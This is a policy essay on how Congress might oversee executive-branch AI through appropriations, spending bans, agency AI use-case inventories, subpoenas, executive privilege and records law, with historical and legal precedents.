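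Developing the models is expensive. Rozenshtein cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the computing clusters used to train them will cost over $100 billion by 2030. A government that wanted its own would have to ask the legislature for the money. Agencies can afford to rent models instead, because the companies spread the cost over all their customers. Renting leaves the executive dependent on a few suppliers, any of which could raise its prices or, as Anthropic did, refuse certain uses. This dependence restrains the executive but doesn't give Congress any say.

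AI systems may also be expensive to set up, even if they save money later, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces them. Suppose connecting the databases and testing the software costs $60 million. Congress can refuse to provide that. But an executive that can redirect $20 million a year could still build the system in three years, and after that Congress could refuse only the $5 million running cost. Legislators who object to a system should therefore do so before it is built.

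### What Congress can still stop

Much of what governments do stays expensive even when the paperwork becomes cheap. Suppose a programme pays out $10 billion in benefits and spends $500 million on administration. If automation cuts the administrative cost by 90%, the total falls from $10.5 billion to $10.05 billion, or about 4%. An agency is very unlikely to have $10.05 billion in spare funds. Warships, prisons and the pipes that the water grants pay for also stay expensive.

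Congress can also use its control over funding for expensive activities as leverage over cheap ones. The argument leaves this out because it treats each activity separately. In 1628 the House of Commons refused Charles I money until he accepted the Petition of Right, which condemned forced loans and taxes without Parliament's consent, as Alito recounts in his Supreme Court dissent. A modern legislature could likewise withhold funding for a $10 billion weapons programme until an agency switched off a $5 million system.

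Carrying out such threats hurts people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In 2026 Congress withheld money to try to restrain immigration enforcement. Airport security officers also went unpaid, and airports were in chaos. Democracy Journal's *Revive Congress’s Fiscal Watchdog* describes how the administration then paid the officers with money appropriated to "safeguard the borders". Legal scholars said this broke the Purpose Statute, which bars agencies from spending money on anything but what Congress appropriated it for. Airport security takes thousands of staff, so C was high, but Congress's refusal still failed because the administration had found a large D.

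Congress can instead forbid an activity by writing that no appropriated money may pay for it. Such a ban applies however little the activity costs. From 2011 Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to move detainees from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. The flights would have cost very little, but Barack Obama, who had promised to close the prison, left office with it still open. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a similar ban on using advanced AI in sensitive work, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless Congress approves the particular system. Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

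A spending ban works only if someone enforces it. In 2014 the Obama administration sent five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. GAO found that the Pentagon had unlawfully spent $988,400 on the transfer, but nobody was prosecuted. *Taking Appropriations Seriously* (Metzger, 2021) argues that the executive can break spending laws with minimal legal consequences. That may be changing, because lawsuits over Trump's challenges to Congress have already led lower courts to abandon their hands-off approach, according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026).

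Banning an activity is also harder than refusing to fund it. Either chamber can refuse money by doing nothing, but a ban has to become law, and the president can veto it. Congress often avoids a veto by attaching bans to large spending bills that the president doesn't want to reject, so even a ban on a cheap activity may depend on the executive needing money for expensive ones.

### Rulers who did without the legislature's money

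Medieval English kings lived mostly on "ordinary" revenue, such as rents from royal land and court fines, which Parliament did not control. This revenue was their D. The Supreme Court majority says that in the 17th century, rising prices and growing demands pushed the cost of government above ordinary revenue, even in peacetime. Kings then needed Parliament to grant them taxes.

Charles I tried to govern without Parliament by lowering C and raising D. He called no Parliament from 1629 to 1640, and for most of that time he kept his costs down by avoiding war. He raised money through ship money, a levy that coastal areas had traditionally paid in wartime. He imposed it in peacetime in 1634 and extended it to inland counties the next year, demanding £208,000. John Hampden, a wealthy landowner, refused to pay, and the judges ruled for the king by only seven to five, which encouraged others to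 refuse. By 1639 the levy was raising less than a fifth of what Charles demanded, and war with the Scots had sharply increased his costs, so he recalled Parliament in 1640.

A ruler can therefore do without the legislature for years while C stays below D, but one war can end the arrangement. The comparison with AI fails on the source of the money. Charles had to take it from people who could see the demand and refuse to pay, whereas a modern agency redirects money that taxpayers have already handed over, so they face no new demand they could refuse.

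King Wilhelm I of Prussia had more success. In 1862 the liberal majority in the lower house refused to fund his army reforms. His new chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, argued that the constitution required the king and both chambers to agree on a budget but had no rule for what happened if they didn't. The government therefore had to carry on, he said. The constitution also let the government keep collecting existing taxes. Bismarck governed without a lawful budget for four years and fought wars against Denmark and Austria. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, the lower house voted by 230 to 75 to approve the spending retrospectively.

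Armies are very expensive, so Prussia shows that a legislature's refusal to approve spending can fail even when governing is expensive, as long as taxes keep coming in and officials keep paying the money out. Most American taxes also continue from year to year without a new vote. But the US Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and an official who spends without one risks prosecution. Bismarck could point to a gap in the Prussian constitution, whereas an American president would have to break an explicit rule and find officials willing to help.

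Some governments have had a large D for decades because they own oil. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such governments can act more independently of their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Taxpayers, by contrast, are more likely to demand representation, according to *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024).

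*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, extends the comparison to governments that would rely on taxes from AI. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. A rich government can treat its citizens generously and still deny them a say in how they are governed.

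Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway had a strong parliament before it found oil, and that parliament votes each year on how much oil money the government may spend. Taxes on AI companies would likewise go to the US Treasury, where Congress would have to appropriate them. Oil also gives a government more money for everything, including weapons and wages, while AI only makes certain activities cheaper, so an agency that uses it would still need money to buy a warship.

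### Agencies that fund themselves

Congress has sometimes given an agency money that doesn't depend on an annual vote. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The bureau can draw the amount its director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap, which was about $734 million in fiscal year 2022. Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this arrangement was not an appropriation.

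In 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law authorising spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. He pointed out that the first Congresses had let the customs service and the Post Office fund themselves from fees. Alito answered that those agencies had narrow missions and had to send their surpluses to the Treasury, while the Bureau has broad powers and may keep and invest what it doesn't spend. He wrote that the Bureau enjoyed financial autonomy "that a Stuart king would envy". The ruling seems to let Congress fund most civilian agencies the way it funds the Bureau, although the majority said other parts of the Constitution might impose limits.

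AI would make such a cap much less restrictive. At $150,000 each, $734 million pays for about 4,900 analysts. At the example's automated price of $5,000 per analyst replaced, it would pay for the work of nearly 147,000, so the agency could do 30 times as much with the same sum from Congress.

Congress wanted to protect the Bureau from financial companies that might lobby over its annual budget, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why the Court's CFPB Decision Is Correct and Important* (2024). The article suggests that annual appropriations might have been wiser. Funding the Bureau outside annual appropriations did not protect it from the president, who has been able to dismiss its director at will since a 2020 ruling. Alito warned that a president could use this power to decide how much the Bureau drew and spent.

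In 2025 Vought, who was also running the Bureau, claimed the Bureau could draw no more money, because the law let it draw only on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" and the Federal Reserve had been operating at a loss. In December Judge Amy Berman Jackson called this a "transparent attempt to starve" the Bureau, Fortune (2025) reported. Vought then requested $145 million to fund it through March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*. Another court ordered him to keep requesting enough money for the Bureau to do its work, the Constitutional Accountability Center reports.

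Congress had also cut the cap by nearly half in July 2025, which shows it can still control a self-funded agency if it can pass a law. In June 2026 the full D.C. Circuit told the trial judge to reconsider an order blocking more than 1,400 layoffs at the Bureau, partly because the Bureau's funding had changed (Mealey's' *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal* (2026)).

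### The people on the payroll

Executives have needed money to pay people, but they have also needed those people to cooperate. Charles I relied on sheriffs and parish constables to collect ship money, and some taxpayers sued them. Officers often couldn't find buyers for the cattle they seized from people who refused to pay. The king's council advised sheriffs to sell the animals cheaply and not to say they had been seized.

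Sir Simonds D'Ewes, who had to collect ship money as sheriff of Suffolk in 1639–40, privately objected to the tax on constitutional grounds. *Sir Simonds D'Ewes and the levying of ship money, 1635–1640* suggests that he avoided both neglect and zeal in collecting it, while finding ways to oppose it. A government that used software to deduct the tax from bank accounts would not have needed his help.

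O'Keefe argues that some soldiers and civil servants will resist an unlawful order because they have their own duty to obey the law, and breaking it can lead to prosecution or ruin their reputations. Developers could build AI systems that always obey, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. In one example, a president who wanted to investigate his opponents would once have needed $150 million and 1,000 willing people, but with automation he might need $5 million and 10 people.

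Large payrolls have not always restrained executives. In the 18th century, British ministers used paid posts and pensions to win over members of Parliament, until reformers such as Edmund Burke got many of the posts abolished. Civil servants can also obstruct lawful orders from an elected government.

The number of people with a say can also shrink without automation. *The Power of the Purse III* (2026) argues that control of spending has moved from departments to the White House, and from lawyers to political operatives, so that far fewer people influence these decisions. Departments have traditionally represented the administration before congressional committees, so those committees may now be dealing with officials who no longer make the decisions.

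### Which activities escape

Congress is most likely to lose control of activities that only turn data the government already holds into information or decisions, such as ranking grant applicants, drafting rules, searching records for suspects and screening officials' emails. Refusing to fund these activities will rarely stop them, so Congress will have to ban them or use funding for something else as leverage. It keeps much more control over benefits, weapons, buildings and detention, provided the executive can't divert large sums as it did for airport security.

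Law enforcement includes both kinds of activity. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically begins enforcement. Suppose it finds a million people and sends each a notice that costs $1. The total would be $1 million, and Congress could hardly prevent the notices by refusing that amount. Arresting and detaining the same people at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion, which Congress could refuse. But a government can often punish people without arresting them. It can stop a payment, cancel a licence or, as Australia did with Robodebt, demand money, and each of these may cost little more than sending a notice.

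## What do governments disclose about their own use of AI?

Congress can ban a cheap AI system only if it knows the system exists, and a $1 licence is unlikely to stand out in a budget. The main public source of information about these systems is the use-case inventory, a list each civilian agency publishes of the ways it uses AI.

President Trump first ordered agencies to publish these lists in December 2020. Two years later, Congress wrote the requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act leaves the details to OMB. Under President Biden, OMB issued a 2024 memorandum that added safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The second Trump administration replaced that memorandum with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which kept the inventories and merged the rights and safety categories into one,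 "high-impact" AI.

The Act requires inventories only through 2027, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. OMB's own instructions have no end date, but OMB can withdraw them. Unless Congress renews the requirement, a president could therefore end the inventories in 2028.

### What an entry contains

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field in an entry. The agency describes the problem the AI is supposed to solve, the benefits it expects and what the system produces. It also gives the stage of development, the start date, the supplier and the data used to train or test the model, and says whether the system uses personal information. For a high-impact system already in full use, the agency answers nine more questions, most of them multiple choice, such as whether anyone tested the system beforehand and whether people can appeal.

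Many everyday uses of commercial AI don't need an entry, so they barely affect the totals. The agency only has to certify that it uses AI for tasks such as drafting briefings, summarising long reports or writing code. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

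### Who decides what is high-impact

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The broader 2024 rule covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" such outcomes. If an official at the water agency read the model's ranking of 900 towns and approved the top 140, the agency could say that the official's judgment was the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

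Agencies have used the narrower wording to downgrade some of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including one that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) excluded uses from the high-impact category for this reason, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) labelled similar ones high-impact.

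Systems labeled high-impact must meet minimum safeguards, and agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies revised their inventories around that deadline, and that some removed the label. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, but OMB's instructions don't mention telling Congress. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so is a poor choice to decide when to waive a safeguard.

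### Counting the uses

The yearly totals come from different counts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers the 2022 inventories of the largest civilian agencies. Brookings counted the later inventories, but Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a different figure for 2024 than Brookings does.

| Inventory | Uses | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
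| 2022 | About 1,200 | Current and planned uses at 20 agencies, in GAO's audit |
| 2023 | 710 | Entries from 21 agencies, counted by Brookings |
| 2024 | 1,757 or about 2,130 | Government Executive's figure, and the one implied by Brookings' percentages |
| 2025 | 3,611 | Individual entries, including planned and retired uses |

The drop from 2022 to 2023 probably reflects a change in what was counted, since nothing suggests that agencies abandoned AI that year. The 2025 count was 105% higher than the lower 2024 figure and about 70% higher than the other.

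Even 70% is too high as a measure of new AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this came from a change in reporting, mainly the addition of research projects. Reported uses at the other agencies grew by about 51%, from roughly 2,110 to 3,190. GAO compared the same 11 agencies across years and found that their reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

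The totals also combine very different kinds of entries. About 9% of the 2025 entries are for uses that agencies have retired, and nearly 60% of those with a known stage are pilots or still in development. According to Brookings, some agencies listed statistical programming languages as AI uses and others didn't. Each use counts once, whether it is a system that decides 20 million cases a year or a tool that three researchers are trying out.

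### What auditors found missing

In its 2023 audit, GAO found that only five of the 20 agencies with inventories had provided complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories, and two had listed things they later decided weren't AI. GAO told all 15 to fix their inventories. DHS submitted a new one, and GAO found gaps in that too.

That audit mostly checked the entries agencies had written. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) also looked for AI that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had left off its internal list. As of June 2025, the list had 126 active uses, up from 10 in 2022. The public could see fewer than half of them, because 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. In one case, the IRS had built a model to select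 tax returns for research audits, and two other units now used it to pick taxpayers for enforcement audits. All three uses shared one entry, so a reader couldn't tell that the model's purpose had changed.

The IRS had also omitted several tools that its criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases. Some officials didn't know that the rules covered AI bought from contractors. Others didn't know that a company the IRS paid to verify taxpayers' identities used AI to do so. Procurement staff had not yet checked thousands of contract documents. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. It accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

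### One entry, read closely

Mobile Fortify is a face-recognition app that ICE officers use on their phones. From its entry in the 2025 inventory of DHS, a legislator can learn that:

- the app went into operation on 20 May 2025;
- CBP owns the models, and the Japanese company NEC supplies CBP;
- ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models itself;
- the app uses personal information;
- testing before deployment and the impact assessment were both "in-progress".

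A committee could learn quite a lot from this disclosure. It would know to question CBP and NEC as well as ICE, and could ask why officers were using a high-impact app before anyone had finished testing it. FedScoop reported that ICE had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. But the public inventory wasn't due until 28 January 2026, when the app had already been running for eight months.

OMB's form has no field for several things the committee would need next:

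- **Model version.** Without it, nobody can tell whether the model in use is the one that somebody tested.
- **Error rate.** For face recognition, this includes how often the app matches a face to the wrong person.
- **Volume.** If 0.5% of scans produced a false match, 2,000 scans would misidentify 10 people and 100,000 scans would misidentify 500.
- **Cost.** The committee can't compare the app with other ways of checking identity.
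- **Instructions.** For a chatbot these are the written prompts. For this app they would include how close a match has to be before it appears on the screen, and what an officer should do next.

An agency could volunteer some of this in the free-text fields. Later changes to the DHS inventory show how much a single field can matter. The earlier version gave no start date for a high-impact tool for immigration interviews. When DHS added one, it showed that the tool had been running for a year, according to FedScoop.

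### Military and intelligence AI

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit AI inventories, so GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, doesn't appear in one. Other agencies can leave out AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons and military command. Civilian agencies may also withhold an entry from the public for the same reasons they can withhold any other record, such as protecting an investigation, but OMB forbids them to do so merely to avoid embarrassment.

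Congress gets other information about secret work. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert operations, he can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders. The committees can order reports on particular subjects, including AI, in their annual authorisation bill. Congress also requires the Pentagon to report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

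The general duty covers activities, though, so an agency can describe an operation without saying that a model chose whom to watch. Ashley Deeks's "double black box", an opaque system inside official secrecy, causes the most trouble here. Congress normally deals with secrecy by letting a few members hear officials' explanations on behalf of the rest. If the officials can't explain why the model flagged someone, those members learn little, and giving more members access wouldn't help. Secrecy also prevents academics and journalists from testing these systems for faults, as they do with public ones.

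A committee can judge how well a model performs without understanding its inner workings. It can ask how many people the system flagged last year, how many turned out to be of no interest, and who checked. Officials can answer in a closed session if they have kept count. The committee has to know the model exists before it can ask, and a classified inventory sent to the intelligence committees each year would at least provide that information.

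### Britain and Canada

Britain asks for more detail than the United States does but has had trouble getting it. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. The template has fields for the model's version, its performance and how often officials use the tool, three of the details missing from the American form. The government made these records mandatory for departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the website had only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

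Since 2020, Canada has required departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. In 2022, a House of Commons committee called for a public register of algorithmic tools. The government launched a register of its own AI systems in November 2025, listing more than 400 from 42 institutions, though the committee's report may not have been the reason.

The United States has far more entries than either of the other two countries, but the totals are a poor measure of openness. Britain leaves out most internal office tools, whereas the American count includes NASA's research. The British figure is still hard to excuse, because a year after the rule took effect the whole British government had published fewer records than many individual American agencies.

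### Has an inventory led Congress to act?

The best-documented case is the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms. It published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. Officials told GAO they had believed there was no AI to report before 2024, but they hadn't asked anyone outside the technology office. The agency had been using a model to look for fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 it compiled an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. Nobody could explain why, because the responsible staff had left and there were no records of the decision.

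On 4 May 2026, the day GAO's report came out, Representative Hillary Scholten introduced the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, which would require the SBA to follow GAO's recommendations. Later that month, the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a broader bill (FedScoop, *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA*), and the full House passed it on 23 June.

The bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), requires the agency to report to two committees every year on its use of AI and the risks, and to brief them within 30 days of each report. The briefing may be more useful than the report, because members can ask about error rates, which the bill doesn't require the agency to write down. During the debate, Representative Johnny Olszewski illustrated what could go wrong by citing a New York City chatbot that journalists had exposed for telling small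 businesses to break the law.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses. In September its internal watchdog, the inspector general, found that the list omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir in January for a fraud-prevention pilot. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed (Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

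None of these steps began because a legislator read an inventory entry and objected to the system it described. Staff may well use inventories to prepare for hearings, which would leave little public trace. The inventories would be more useful to them if Congress wrote the missing fields into the law when it decides whether to renew the Act after 2027, instead of letting OMB decide the form. Britain's template already includes three of those fields.

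## Can a legislature compel the executive to hand over AI records?

A committee can learn from an inventory entry that an agency uses a model, but it needs the agency's records to find out what the model did. Suppose the chair of a House committee hears that the water agency's model favoured towns that could afford a professional grant writer. She asks for the scores of all 900 applications and the instructions the model followed, and the agency refuses.

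### From letter to lawsuit

Her first request would have been a letter. Any member of Congress can send one, but agencies often don't answer. Just Security's *The Anti-Stonewalling Playbook*, an article by a former Justice Department official who dealt with dozens of congressional investigations, explains that a few agency lawyers handle requests from many committees at once. They hand over harmless documents first and put off arguments about sensitive ones.

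Her next step is a subpoena, a binding order to produce documents or testify. Most House chairs can issue one alone. In the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service, only the chairs of the homeland security committee and its investigations subcommittee can issue one without the senior minority member's consent. Other Senate chairs usually need that consent or a committee vote. Minority members can get a subpoena only if enough of the majority vote with them.

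The two sides then usually negotiate. The agency might offer a briefing, then a summary of the scores, then a chance for staff to read the instructions in a locked room. Delay helps the agency, because a House subpoena lapses when the two-year Congress ends.

If talks fail, the House can vote to hold an official in contempt, a crime that carries up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it doesn't charge officials who withhold information on the president's instructions. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt, and his own department declined to prosecute him. Each chamber can also arrest people itself, but neither seems to have done so since the 1930s.

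The remaining option is a civil suit, which the House can authorise by a vote of the chamber or of a five-member leadership group in which the majority party has three seats. Senators can filibuster a resolution to sue, and the law that lets the Senate enforce subpoenas in court does not cover executive officials who claim a governmental privilege.

Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* counts five House enforcement suits since 2008. None ended until a president of the other party had taken office. The first, over the dismissal of US attorneys, took about a year. The suit against Attorney General Eric Holder took almost seven years, although his department handed over some of the documents while the case was pending.

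In August 2019 the House Judiciary Committee sued Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, to make him testify about whether Trump had obstructed an investigation. The committee won in November, but a three-judge appeals panel dismissed the case. In August 2020 the full D.C. Circuit ruled 7–2 that the committee had standing, meaning that McGahn's refusal to testify had harmed it in a way that courts can address. Later that month the same panel dismissed the case again, because no statute gave the House a right to sue. The Biden administration then let McGahn testify in private, and the court vacated the panel's second decision. House committees therefore have standing in Washington's federal courts, but no appeals court has settled whether they also need a statute that lets them sue. Hungar (2021), a former general counsel of the House, told a committee that the previous dozen years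 had cast "substantial doubt" on Congress's ability to make officials comply.

### What Congress may demand

The courts have said much more about what Congress may ask for than about how it can enforce its requests. *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) arose from a Senate inquiry into why an attorney general had failed to prosecute people involved in an oil-lease scandal. The Supreme Court upheld a demand for his brother's testimony. It held that Congress needs the power to investigate in order to legislate, and that the subject need only be one on which it could pass a law. Congress can clearly legislate on how federal grants are scored, so that subject qualifies.

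The chair does not have to know the name of every log file either. In 1960 the Court accepted a subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organisation, reasoning that the committee could hardly have known exactly what the organisation kept.

The Court was stricter in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), when House committees subpoenaed Trump's financial records from his banks and accountants. It told judges to consider whether a committee could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well the committee had shown a legislative purpose, and how much the demand would burden the president. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as not affecting ordinary investigations of agencies. The ruling probably wouldn't protect the water agency's scores, but a president would surely cite it if a committee wanted chats from the president's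 own chatbot account.

A 1928 law might help minority members. It requires agencies to give information to any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, who ask for it. In 2017 House Democrats used it to request records about Trump's lease of a government building for his Washington hotel. The agency refused, and the members sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that they had standing, but in 2023 they dropped the case after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, and the Court vacated the ruling. The law still applies, but no binding decision establishes that members can enforce it.

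### Grounds for refusing

Executive privilege is a president's claimed right to withhold certain communications from Congress and the courts. Officials use the term for claims of very different strength, and sometimes add secrecy rules that aren't privileges at all:

- **Presidential communications.** This covers advice to the president and the work his close advisers do to prepare it. It can protect a whole document, facts included, and a committee needs a strong reason to overcome it.
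- **Deliberative process.** This covers drafts and opinions from before a decision. It is weaker, generally doesn't protect facts, and can give way when there is evidence of misconduct.
- **Law enforcement.** Agencies use this to protect open investigations and investigative methods.
- **Classification.** Secrecy rules restrict who may read a document and where. They don't by themselves entitle an agency to refuse a committee whose members may see classified material, although presidents claim the final say over access.

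A score looks more like a fact than an opinion, so a claim of deliberative process privilege should be weak. But the agency could say that the score was only advice to the official who approved the ranking. An agency that calls its model advisory to keep it off the high-impact list also has a better argument for withholding the model's output.

### Which AI records will exist

A subpoena can't recover a record that the agency has deleted. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies, in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what officials do with it, such as whether they rely on it for a decision or circulate it. The table applies the guidance to seven kinds of material, and the last column lists the objections an agency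 or vendor would probably raise.

| Material | Must the agency keep it? | Usual holder | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | If it saves them in its own system and uses them for official work | Agency, vendor or both | Deliberative process |
| Outputs | If it saves them and uses them for official business | Agency, vendor or both | Deliberative process, for drafts |
| System instructions (standing orders to the model) | Probably, if the agency or its contractor wrote them | Agency; vendor for its own | Law enforcement, trade secrets |
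| Evaluation results | Yes, for the agency's own tests | Agency; vendor for earlier tests | Deliberative process, for opinions |
| Audit logs | Once it captures them and uses them for official business | Agency or vendor | Law enforcement, classification |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | If it built or significantly modified the model | Usually the vendor | Trade secrets, classification |
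| Vendor contracts | Yes, for a set period | Agency and vendor | Trade secrets, classification |

If the document is presidential, the White House could claim the stronger privilege for most of these records. The model's weights are the hardest to get and probably the least useful, since a committee can learn more from the scores, the instructions and the version number.

The guidance leaves a lot to the agency. Some products let users switch the audit trail off, and a trail that an employee keeps only for convenience is likely to be a personal file. An agency may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one it used to create a later record, once the later one exists. The water agency could argue that the 900 scores were intermediary and the list of 140 winners was the record. The guidance also requires records policies to protect the rights of people the agency affects and make possible "a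 proper scrutiny by the Congress". Those are good reasons to keep the scores, but the agency decides whether to keep them.

Before arguing about access, a committee should therefore send the agency a letter asking it to preserve its records. Destroying documents to obstruct a congressional investigation is a crime, though again the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The House can also question the engineer who set up the model. Most of its committees can currently take sworn depositions, and House rules bar agency lawyers from them, a rule the executive disputes.

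Agencies can find logs quickly when they want to. In February 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal went to the Justice Department to read files on Jeffrey Epstein. About 23 hours later, Attorney General Pam Bondi arrived at a hearing with a document headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History", according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats. Jayapal confirmed that the document was accurate. A committee that agrees to inspect AI records on an agency's own computers risks having its searches tracked in the same way.

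### A president's own model

White House records come under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes them public property and requires the president to preserve them. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole Act unconstitutional and said the president need not obey it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) replies that the Supreme Court upheld a similar law covering Nixon's tapes in 1977, and that the Constitution lets Congress make rules for government property. It adds that the Act gives Congress no access to a sitting president's records.

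In May Judge John Bates ordered most staff in the president's executive office to comply with the Presidential Records Act, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026), a page on an anonymous tracking site. The administration appealed, and at a hearing in October the appeals judges pressed its lawyer on what would limit the president's power over his work documents (Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

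The outcome could decide whether a president has to keep records of his conversations with AI. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) predicts that presidents will consult a model built for the Oval Office that draws on secret and public data from across the government. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, was replying to Rozenshtein in the online journal *Lawfare*. Rozenshtein had instead imagined a model of the president's views that officials everywhere would consult.

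These two designs should get different protection. A president's question to his own model is clearly a presidential communication. A Treasury employee who asks a model whether her email fits the president's policy is not communicating with the president or his close advisers, and courts have generally confined the privilege to their communications. An administration might well argue that the model speaks for the president. If judges accepted that, routine agency paperwork would gain the strongest form of executive privilege.

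DiNapoli suggests that Congress could bar spending on a presidential model unless it keeps prompts, outputs and logs.

### Asking the company instead

A committee can also subpoena the company that supplies the model. The Justice Department shields officials from contempt charges, but it has no reason to do the same for a company. The company may also hold material that the agency never saved. According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that sits on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude, so the agency may have no duty to keep a copy.

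Trade secrets and confidentiality clauses don't generally excuse a company from a congressional subpoena, though committees often agree to keep sensitive material private. Some companies welcome a subpoena because it gives them a legal reason to hand over material their contracts require them to keep confidential. Anthropic might have welcomed one in 2026, while it was suing the Pentagon, but a company hoping for its next contract would be more likely to ask the agency what to do.

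The executive can then go to court. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps that no judge had approved. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. In *United States v. AT&T* (1977), the D.C. Circuit refused to rule for either branch. It said both had a constitutional duty to look for a compromise, and it let congressional staff compare a sample of edited memos with the originals.

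The same method would work for AI logs. An agency could provide a summary of 20,000 decisions, and committee staff could pick 200 at random and check them against the full entries. Staff would find out whether the summary was accurate without collecting everyone's personal data.

The committee also can't tell whom to subpoena until it knows what records the company holds. The contract may require the company to delete prompts after a few days, or the model may run on government servers the company can't access. In February, Van Hollen (2026) and other senators asked the Pentagon whether X "or any third party" would have access to the prompts, outputs and logs from the Pentagon's use of Grok.

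### What happened to the demands of 2025 and 2026

The largest demand for AI records concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. In March 2025 Gerald Connolly, then the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to agencies about reports that DOGE was putting personal data into AI tools (WIRED's *Democrats Demand Answers on DOGE’s Use of AI*). In a fact sheet, *Resolution of Inquiry* (2025), House Oversight Democrats complained that the administration had not clearly answered the committee's earlier requests.

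On 1 April Melanie Stansbury, a Democrat on the committee, introduced a resolution of inquiry, a House request for facts from the president or a department. If a committee doesn't report the resolution within 14 legislative days, members can try to force a vote in the full House. In *Of inquiry requesting the President to transmit certain documents*, Stansbury (2025) requested 11 kinds of material, including "all records, logs, code, certificates, and configurations" for the systems DOGE staff had accessed while training or deploying AI. Later that month, 48 House Democrats wrote to OMB asking it to explain DOGE's use of AI (Nextgov, *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use*, 2025).

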